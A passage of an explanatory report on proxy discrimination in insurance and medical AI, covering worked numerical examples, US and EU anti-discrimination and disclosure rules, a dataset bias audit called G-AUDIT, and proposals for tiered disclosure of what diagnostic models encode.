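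The test is to compare people who share the suspected trait. Membership would probably stop predicting claims among people with the same genetic risk, but it would predict them as well as before among people of the same race. On this definition, the insurer is therefore not discriminating by proxy for race, although African Americans pay more. Prince (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, gave insurance legislators a simpler case, in which shopping at a men's clothing store predicts car insurance claims because it indicates gender.

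Proxy discrimination is not always illegal. Federal law bars health insurers and employers from discriminating based on genetic information, but the rules for life insurers vary by state.

### A signal that predicts only through the group

A hypothetical insurer has 1,000 customers, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. Each year 20% of group A and 10% of group B make a claim. The insurer's model finds a signal in shopping records that is present for 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Within each group, people with the signal are no more likely to claim than people without it.

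| | Claims in group A | Claims in group B | Claims overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the signal | 80 of 400 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |
| Without the signal | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 60 of 500 (12%) |

An insurer that doesn't record group membership sees only the last column, where the signal looks useful. The difference disappears within each group, so all of the signal's predictive value comes from group membership.

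Suppose each claim costs $10,000 and the insurer charges customers their expected cost. Without the signal, everyone pays $1,500. With it, people who have the signal pay $1,800 and the rest pay $1,200, so group A pays $1,680 on average and group B pays $1,320. But a member of group B who has the signal pays $1,800, although their expected cost is $1,000.

### How much of a mixed signal is legitimate?

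Many real signals would also carry some information within groups. Here is the same example with such a signal, and with the overall risks still at 20% for group A and 10% for group B.

| | Risk in group A | Risk in group B | Risk overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the signal | 21% | 14% | 19.6% |
| Without the signal | 16% | 9% | 10.4% |
| Difference | 5 points | 5 points | 9.2 points |

Five of the 9.2 points remain when the insurer compares people in the same group. The other 4.2 arise because most people with the signal belong to group A. By this measure, about 54% of the signal's value does not depend on the group.

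Statisticians often judge a predictor by how much of the variation in risk it accounts for, and this measure gives a much lower figure for the legitimate share. Half the customers have the signal, so on its own it accounts for (9.2 ÷ 2)² ≈ 21.2, in squared percentage points. If the insurer already knew everyone's group, the signal would add only 0.8 × 0.2 × 5² = 4, which is 19% of 21.2. A regulator would therefore have to choose a measure before calculating the legitimate share.

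Arithmetic also can't show that either part is legitimate. The five points could be a proxy for some other characteristic, such as disability. The difference between the groups might have a cause that the insurer could measure directly. Suppose 75% of group A and 25% of group B live in damp houses, and the risk is 25% in a damp house and 5% in a dry one, regardless of group. The overall risks would then be 20% for group A and 10% for group B, as in the original example.

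An insurer that recorded damp could then drop the signal and stop discriminating by proxy, because group membership would add nothing to its predictions. But it would charge $2,500 for a damp house and $500 for a dry one. Group A would pay $2,000 on average and group B $1,000, a gap nearly three times as large as with the signal.

### Too wide and too narrow

Prince and Schwarcz's definition covers both mixed and pure signals, because it requires only that part of a signal's usefulness come from its correlation with the group. It would seem to cover even a signal that got 1% of its usefulness that way. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) holds that some uses of proxies are appropriate, so it adds a separate human judgement about each use. A model that infers a patient's sex while estimating the risk of breast cancer would presumably be judged appropriate.

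In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) compares the rival definitions and concludes that no single one is clearly correct. An auditor can measure correlation in so many ways that they could go "proxy fishing" and label almost any feature a proxy. This is mainly a problem for definitions that rely on correlation alone. Prince and Schwarcz also require the correlation to be a reason why the feature is useful, which excludes many of these features. But where groups differ in income and health, many strong predictors will get some of their predictive power from those differences.

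The definition is too narrow for someone whose main concern is harm. It leaves out the African American members of the Facebook group. It also leaves out the hospital algorithm that ranked Black patients as needing less help, because the harm came from using cost as the label for illness. Disparate impact can cover both cases, so the narrow definition matters more if governments stop enforcing disparate impact.

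*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) notes that Americans originally used the term "proxy discrimination" for intentional discrimination, and argues that some proxies amount to direct discrimination. In one British case, a council let people of state pension age swim free, which at the time meant women from 60 and men from 65. In 1990 the House of Lords ruled that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council had meant no harm. The signal in the example is much less closely tied to its group than pension age was to sex, since a fifth of group B has it too.

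Fagan (2025) writes in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* that US law has no clear test for racial proxies. Fagan proposes that when two tools are equally accurate, a company should use the one with the weaker total proxy power. This would be a useful tie-breaker, but it wouldn't decide the insurer example, because dropping the signal makes the insurer's predictions less accurate. Fagan accepts that such cases are harder.

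### Why deleting the characteristic does not help

The insurer in the example never recorded anyone's group, but group A still paid more. Prince and Schwarcz consider this almost inevitable when a forbidden trait predicts the outcome and the permitted data can't capture the same information more directly. If the company removes an obvious proxy such as a postcode, the model finds a less obvious one. Weak proxies also predict group membership better in combination. Of the people with three independent signals like the one in the example, about 98% would be in group A.

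Using the characteristic during development can work better. Prince and Schwarcz suggest, among other remedies, statistical models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables. For the mixed signal, the insurer would fit a model that includes both the group and the signal. It would then calculate each customer's risk twice, once as a member of each group, and take the average. Customers with the signal would get 17.5% and those without it 12.5%, which keeps only the five-point difference the signal makes between members of the same group. With the pure proxy, everyone would get 15%.

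Both the test and the correction require knowing which customers belong to which group. Many companies don't collect this information, and US credit rules generally forbid lenders from asking applicants about race, with exceptions such as home loans.

Companies can instead estimate race from names and addresses, but errors in the estimates make a proxy look more legitimate than it is. Suppose the insurer's estimates are right for 80% of each group, with errors unrelated to the signal. Among people it labels as group A, those with the pure proxy would have a risk of 19.4%, compared with 15% for those without it. The signal would seem to predict a 4.4-point difference in risk within the group, when the true difference is zero.

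### The US rule on patient care tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. One of the regulations under it, 45 CFR 92.210, covers "patient care decision support tools", which include AI models that inform clinical decisions. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, sets out three requirements for hospitals, health insurers and other covered organisations:

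- They must not discriminate through the use of these tools.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use "input variables or factors that measure race" or another listed characteristic.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The rule is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider 2024 regulation, but only to the extent that they expanded the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The Federal Register notice of the decision (2026) lists the affected provisions, and section 92.210 is not among them.

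However, fewer practices probably count as racial discrimination under the rule now. The Section 1557 regulations incorporate specific prohibitions from the rules for Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans racial discrimination by recipients of federal money. The Title VI rules changed in 2026.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order can't repeal a statute, but agencies can rewrite their own regulations and choose which cases to pursue. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December 2025. The U.S. Department of Education and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did the same in July 2026.

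The HHS rule took effect immediately. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) explains that HHS deleted its ban on criteria and methods that have the effect of discriminating by race. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can't bring disparate impact claims under Title VI themselves, so the change leaves them without a remedy for disparate impact under that law. Other statutes, such as the Fair Housing Act, still recognise disparate impact. HHS will continue to consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intentional discrimination.

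Credit rules have moved in the same direction. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule, effective in July, that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, its main regulation on discrimination in lending. It is still illegal for lenders to discriminate intentionally, including through a proxy chosen for that purpose.

The HHS change applies only to race, colour and national origin. With some exceptions, the department's age rules, which Section 1557 also incorporates, still prohibit actions that have the effect of excluding people because of their age. A hospital could therefore face a stronger legal challenge if its model misses more disease in younger adults than if it misses more in Black patients.

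### Colorado's two laws

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The law placed obligations on developers, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). It never took effect. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026.

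The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes it as narrower. It drops the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and relies instead on notices, explanations and human review of automated decisions. Someone harmed by a proxy would have to turn mainly to older anti-discrimination laws.

It is unclear how strictly Colorado will enforce the new law. Crenshaw (2026) wrote *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group that wants more time to comply. According to the comments, the detailed rules were still in draft in late October, and the attorney general's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports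 that enforcement is suspended after Elon Musk's xAI sued over the earlier law in April. But Zweifel-Keegan, writing in late November, still treats 1 January as the deadline for companies to comply.

Colorado's insurance law of 2021 comes closer to a ban on harmful proxies. It applies to insurers that use outside consumer data, such as shopping habits, or models based on such data. An insurer discriminates unfairly if three things are true:

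1. The data or model correlates with race, sex or another listed characteristic.
2. Its use leads to disproportionately negative outcomes for that group.
3. Those outcomes exceed the "reasonable correlation" with the insurer's actual business, such as its losses.

The law doesn't require intent to discriminate. Colorado wrote detailed governance rules for life insurers, then extended them to health and private car insurers in October 2025. A draft testing rule from 2023 would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, which creates the problem of mistaken labels described above.

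### The European Union

The EU's AI Act bans systems that sort individual people by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Software that guessed people's sexual orientation from dating photographs would clearly violate it. The ban does not cover inferring sex, age or income, and it exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets and some police work.

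EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as race and health, which makes it difficult to test for proxies. Article 10(5) of the AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. They must also limit access, keep the data from other organisations, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

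High-risk systems include many AI medical devices and AI that prices life or health insurance. The duties for these systems were due to begin in August 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reform also extends the allowance for sensitive data beyond high-risk systems.

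### An X-ray model that encodes race

Encoding race does not by itself break any of these laws, which concern how organisations treat people. Few experiments have found clear evidence that a diagnostic model uses race in ways that harm patients, but a US hospital still has to decide whether it must check for this.

An X-ray image measures how much radiation passes through the body, so a hospital could argue that its model has no input "that measures" race and that the duty to identify risky tools doesn't apply. The phrase "that measures" fits a formula that takes the patient's race as an input much better than it fits a neural network. But neural networks can recover race from the image, and the general ban on discrimination covers every tool, whatever its inputs. A cautious hospital would compare the model's error rates by race.

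Suppose a model catches fewer pleural effusions in Black patients than in White patients, as Glocker and colleagues found. Nobody intended this difference, so HHS would now need evidence beyond the difference itself before treating it as racial discrimination. One could object that a model has no intentions, so a duty to reduce "the risk of discrimination" from a tool would mean very little if only intent counted. No court appears to have settled this question.

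Correcting the difference with a separate threshold for Black patients could carry more legal risk than leaving it uncorrected. When announcing the July rule, the head of HHS's civil rights office said the department would not pressure doctors to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". Lowering the threshold for everyone, or setting it by the type of X-ray, would be legally safer.

A European hospital could be liable even if it meant no harm. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers healthcare and prohibits neutral-looking practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The hospital would have to explain why it couldn't use a fairer model or threshold. The AI Act's ban on biometric sorting probably wouldn't apply, because the model's purpose is to find disease. A product sold to guess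 patients' race from their scans would be much more likely to fall under the ban.

### An insurer that cannot explain its signal

Suppose a life insurer in Colorado uses the pure proxy from the example without knowing what it tracks. If A and B are racial groups, the signal correlates with race and group A pays more. The insurer could argue that the signal's correlation with its losses is real, since 18% of people with the signal make a claim, compared with 12% of people without it. A regulator could answer that the correlation is not reasonable because it vanishes within each group. The statute doesn't specify whether to measure the correlation across everyone or within each group, and the insurer would win only if it is measured across everyone.

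European rules are clearer if A and B are men and women. Since December 2012, EU law has barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums for the same new policy. The European Commission's guidelines let insurers keep factors that correlate with sex if they are true risk factors in their own right. For example, a car insurer may charge more for a large engine, even though men drive more powerful cars on average. The pure proxy would fail this test because it predicts nothing within either sex. The mixed signal is harder to judge because it is partly a risk factor and partly a proxy.

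US health insurance law largely avoids the question by listing the factors insurers may use. Premiums for individuals and small employers can vary only with age, tobacco use, location and whether the policy covers a family, so an unexplained signal can't change the price, whatever it tracks. Prince and Schwarcz include this approach among their possible remedies. It also excludes signals that accurately predict risk, but in health insurance that is deliberate, because the law is meant to make healthy people share the costs of those who are ill.

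## What developers must disclose about medical AI

The rules on what a developer must tell hospitals and insurers about a medical model are separate from discrimination law, which governs how those institutions treat people. Suppose a company sells a program that detects pleural effusion on chest X-rays. Its engineers have found that a probe can identify patients' race from the model's internal representation, and that much of the model's accuracy comes from a pattern in the image that nobody can name. No US or EU rule appears to explicitly require the company to disclose either fact, though some come close.

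| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must the company disclose that the model encodes race? | Must it disclose that the main signal has no name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA transparency principles | Voluntary | No | No, they cover the model's logic only "when available" |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft | No, but it recommends results by race | No |
| US "source attributes" | End on 28 December | No, only whether race is an input | No |
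| EU AI Act, instructions for use | Apply to medical devices from August 2028 | Only if it creates a foreseeable risk | Not directly |
| EU AI Act, right to an explanation | Leaves out most medical devices | No | Possibly, for uses such as life insurance |

### Guidance from the FDA

The FDA regulates programs like this one as medical devices. In June 2024, it and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. The principles call for giving patients and doctors clear information about a device's intended use, development and performance, including known biases and gaps in the evidence. A company that followed the spirit of these principles would disclose that it couldn't explain its model, but the wording allows it to leave this out.

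FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is more detailed. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), this draft guidance covers what manufacturers should submit to the agency and how they should design and maintain their devices. It recommends test results for subgroups such as sex, age and race, and a label describing the model's inputs, performance and known limitations to users.

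A manufacturer that followed the draft would report how often the program misses fluid in Black and White patients. It would have no particular reason to mention the probe, because the draft covers how well a device works for each group, not what its internal representation contains. That is defensible, since unequal errors matter more to patients than what the program encodes. The draft's omission of unexplained signals is harder to defend, because if the FDA doesn't know that a signal is unexplained, it has less reason to ask for the tests on other machines and in other wards that would reveal a hidden shortcut.

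The guidance still appears to be a draft. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) advised manufacturers on the draft in May. FDA has put the final version on its B-list of documents it will publish if it has the resources. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In August, FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, but the paper creates no duties.

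### The federal label for predictive tools

The most detailed US disclosure rule covers hospitals' electronic health record software, which often includes predictive tools such as sepsis alerts. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs the certification programme for this software. More than 96% of US hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since January 2025, developers have had to provide 31 pieces of information, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supply as part of the software.

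ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) gives the official list of what developers must disclose. It includes who paid for the tool, which patients it is for, who was left out of the training data, what the developer did about fairness, and how well the tool performs on data from elsewhere. Developers may mark some entries as unavailable, including all the results of external tests, so a hospital would at least know when it had no such results to rely on.

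The developer must also state whether the tool uses race as an input feature. The rule defines race using a data standard for health records, so race here means a field in the patient's record. The X-ray program receives only an image, so the correct answer would be no. A hospital that read "race: not used" could easily and wrongly conclude that the model has no information about race.

The rule also requires developers to analyse the risks of each tool, including risks to fairness and "intelligibility". An unnamed signal could come up in that analysis, but the list has no entry for it. The rule might not cover the X-ray program at all if the hospital bought it separately from its records software.

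These requirements are about to end. ONC published a rule known as HTI-5 in October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. ONC had proposed abolishing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule abolishes only 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026), but it still drops the source attributes. It also ends the duty to manage each tool's risks, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

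Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and ONC considers safety a matter for the FDA and the anti-discrimination rule on patient care tools. But the FDA doesn't review many of the tools in health records, which leaves the anti-discrimination rule as the only federal safeguard for those tools.

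### Europe's instructions for use

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's accuracy, any foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health or fundamental rights and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. If a provider knew that its model used race in a way that caused missed illness, the instructions would have to cover that risk. Encoding race probably wouldn't count as such a risk on its own.

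The provider must describe any features that help to explain the system's output. A doctor who finds no such description might suspect that the signal is unexplained. The provider must also keep a technical file for regulators that covers the system's general logic and possible sources of discrimination. A probe result or removal test would fit better in that file than in instructions for a busy radiologist.

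Medical devices don't have to comply with the newer EU rules until August 2028. Until then, the older rules on medical devices require instructions that state a device's performance and limitations.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. It covers listed uses such as emergency triage and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A patient whose effusion the program missed would therefore have no right to an explanation under this article. A customer whose life insurance premium depended on a model might have one, and the insurer would then have to explain the "main elements" of the decision. That would be difficult if the insurer could not name the signal the model used.

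### Voluntary standards and what companies report

Model cards were voluntary before regulators adopted them. Margaret Mitchell, a critic of the dating-photograph study, proposed them with colleagues in 2019. Under their proposal, each card would include separate results for different groups of people and for combinations of groups, such as older women.

TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for research papers about clinical prediction models. Researchers who follow it report performance in important subgroups and describe what they did about fairness. The STANDING Together recommendations (2024) are 29 items about data, which include recording who is missing from a dataset and testing models on groups at risk of harm. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to them. Neither document has an item for what a model encodes or for signals that no one has named. A model card could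 easily include both, since its format is flexible.

Companies often publish much less than these standards recommend. In 2024 Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public documents on 692 AI devices authorised by 2023. The documents gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests for only 3.6% of the devices, about 25, and did not give ages for 82%. HMP Global Learning Network's *Limited demographic data transparency found* reports that so much demographic information was missing for devices for Alzheimer's and related dementias that researchers couldn't judge whether the patients in the training and test data were representative. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026), which announces a review from the same year of subgroup reporting for commercial radiology AI, warns that such products may be amplifying bias against some groups.

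Muralidharan and colleagues counted only what the public documents contain. FDA staff may have seen more in confidence, so a gap in these documents doesn't prove that nobody tested the device on different groups. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the device can't see any confidential results.

### Checking the data before release

A developer can look for some problems before training a model. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA describe a dataset audit called G-AUDIT. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported its publication in July.

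The audit examines every attribute that someone has recorded about the patients or the images, such as age, clinic or type of camera. It gives each attribute two scores. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis:

utility = *H*(diagnosis) − *H*(diagnosis, once the attribute is known)

*H* is uncertainty, measured in bits. Suppose a collection has 100 malignant and 100 benign skin images. The diagnosis of a randomly chosen image is as uncertain as a coin flip, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. Suppose also that 80 of the malignant images contain a ruler, because a cancer clinic uses rulers to track growths, but only 20 of the benign images do. Someone who knows whether an image contains a ruler can guess its diagnosis correctly 80% of the time. This reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so the ruler has a utility of 0.28.

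Detectability is how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. The researchers train a network to predict the attribute and measure how much its predictions reveal about the true values. When the disease affects the image, they do this separately for malignant and benign cases. Otherwise the network could predict a ruler by detecting a tumour, which would make the ruler seem easier to detect than it is.

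The attributes that score high on both are the greatest risk, because a model could find them and would gain from using them. The researchers tested the audit on a public collection of 25,331 skin images:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
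| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's height can be a proxy for the camera or the clinic, even though it has nothing to do with cancer. The team resized all the images to the same dimensions before the audit, but the network could still detect their original size. A developer who checked only age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three top-ranked attributes.

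Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but revealed nothing about the diagnosis, so a model could encode it but would have no reason to use it. The collection could still be unfair to people with dark skin. If it contained hardly any of them, the utility of skin colour would also be close to zero, and a model trained on the collection might work badly for them.

The utility scores look small, so the researchers estimated how much a shortcut of that strength could reduce a model's performance. They added an artificial mark to the images, gave it the same utility as the real attributes, and trained models on the marked images. When they reversed the link between the mark and the diagnosis in the test images, AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since a new hospital is unlikely to have exactly the opposite pattern.

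The audit also works on text. One test used 5,201 passages from medical notes, and the task was to recognise stigmatising language about patients. For two of the three kinds of language studied, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that used the specialty as a shortcut could still produce different results for different racial groups. In a third test, on the records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were the absence of a measurement, such as temperature.

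Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect what models learn. In the intensive-care data, detectability correlated with how well a probe could recover the same attributes from a trained model, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.92. An earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), used hundreds of trained models to show that such screening reliably detects nearly invisible marks that bias a model.

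Drenkow and colleagues say that the audit generates hypotheses, which experts then have to judge. A medically relevant attribute, which a model ought to use, can also score high on both measures. The scores describe the data, so they don't show whether a finished model uses an attribute or whether anyone is harmed. They also aren't comparable between datasets, so a regulator couldn't set one pass mark for all products.

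The audit can't find a signal that nobody has recorded. It would have flagged eyeliner in the Los Angeles eye photographs only if staff had noted who was wearing make-up. The X-ray company could use the audit to learn that race was detectable in its training images and associated with the diagnosis, but the audit would not help with the unnamed pattern.

### Objections to disclosing more

Companies may object that disclosure gives away trade secrets, and for a model's weights the objection is fair. But a table of error rates for Black and White patients wouldn't help a competitor build a similar model. A newly identified signal is a harder case because it may be the company's most valuable asset.

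A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in February 2025 offers a possible compromise between disclosure and trade secrecy. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. If a company says that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the customer's interests against the company's. The ruling concerns automated decisions, so it wouldn't normally apply when a doctor makes the diagnosis, but the same kind of review could work for medical models.

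ONC objected that clinicians don't read the information. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of commenters on this part of HTI-5 opposed it, and some pointed out that the main readers are hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* supports them, reporting that the rule had led several large academic medical centres to adopt model cards in their oversight of AI. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the source attributes to a nutrition label. Few shoppers study nutrition labels, but manufacturers know that dietitians can.

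Aside from bedside use, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Hospitals' use of the documents doesn't show that patients benefited. But ONC proposed removing the requirement after only about a year, which left little time to measure a benefit.

Disclosure can also cause needless alarm. Since a probe can detect race from almost any chest X-ray network, a warning on one product might push a hospital towards a rival product that encodes race just as strongly but whose maker hasn't disclosed it. Voluntary disclosure therefore puts honest companies at a disadvantage, which a rule requiring all companies to disclose would avoid. Companies could also reduce the alarm by reporting the probe's result on an untrained network for comparison.

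The risk of misuse is a weaker objection to disclosure here. A company's statement that its model encodes race would do little to help someone infer race from X-rays, because that person can already read the published research and would still need a trained network.

### Who should be told what

One alternative to publishing everything is tiered disclosure, in which each audience gets the information it can use. For the X-ray program, it might look like this:

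| Audience | Information |
|---|---|
| Regulator | The dataset audit, probe results with an untrained network for comparison, removal tests, explanations that failed, and access to the model |
| Hospital staff who choose and monitor software | Error rates by group at the recommended threshold, whether removing race changed them, the machines and hospitals in the tests, and the fact that the main signal has no name |
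| Doctor | The patients and types of X-ray for which the program is less reliable |
| Patient | That a program contributed to the diagnosis and how often it is wrong, with more detail on request |

Hospital staff can act on error rates, but not on being told only that the model encodes race. If developers disclose that a signal is unidentified, staff can retest the model whenever the X-ray department changes its machines. Patients who want to know less can ignore the offer of more detail.

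A big advantage of full publication is that outside researchers could look for problems in commercial products. They were able to find many of the problems with chest X-ray models because hospitals had released large collections of images that anyone could use to train a network. To run a removal test on a commercial product, they also need access to its internal representations. But publishing those would help attackers find out whose X-rays were in the training data. A hospital might also struggle to find the few figures it needs in thousands of pages of test results.

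Another weakness of tiered disclosure is that the regulator may not publish what it learns. Nonalgorithmic describes a recent example from Medicare, which is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six AI suppliers over problems that included apparently inaccurate denials, and did not tell the public. The demands became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. Patients and doctors had good reason to want to know at the time that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the figure rose to 84% after people reviewed them.

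It is better for developers to vary the detail by audience but keep very little secret. They should publish the hospital's version so that patients' groups and researchers can read it and compare products. They should keep confidential only what could identify patients or let a competitor copy the model, and they should let approved outside researchers test the model itself under supervision. A company that wants to delay naming a new signal while it applies for a patent can still publish the error rates and state that it is withholding the name.

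US hospitals can require disclosure through their purchase contracts without waiting for a new rule. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 source attributes into those contracts and to ask for them again with each update. Hospitals could also ask for removal tests and whether anyone has identified the main signal. A large hospital group can probably insist on these terms, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the supplier offers, which is a good argument for having the same rule for everyone.
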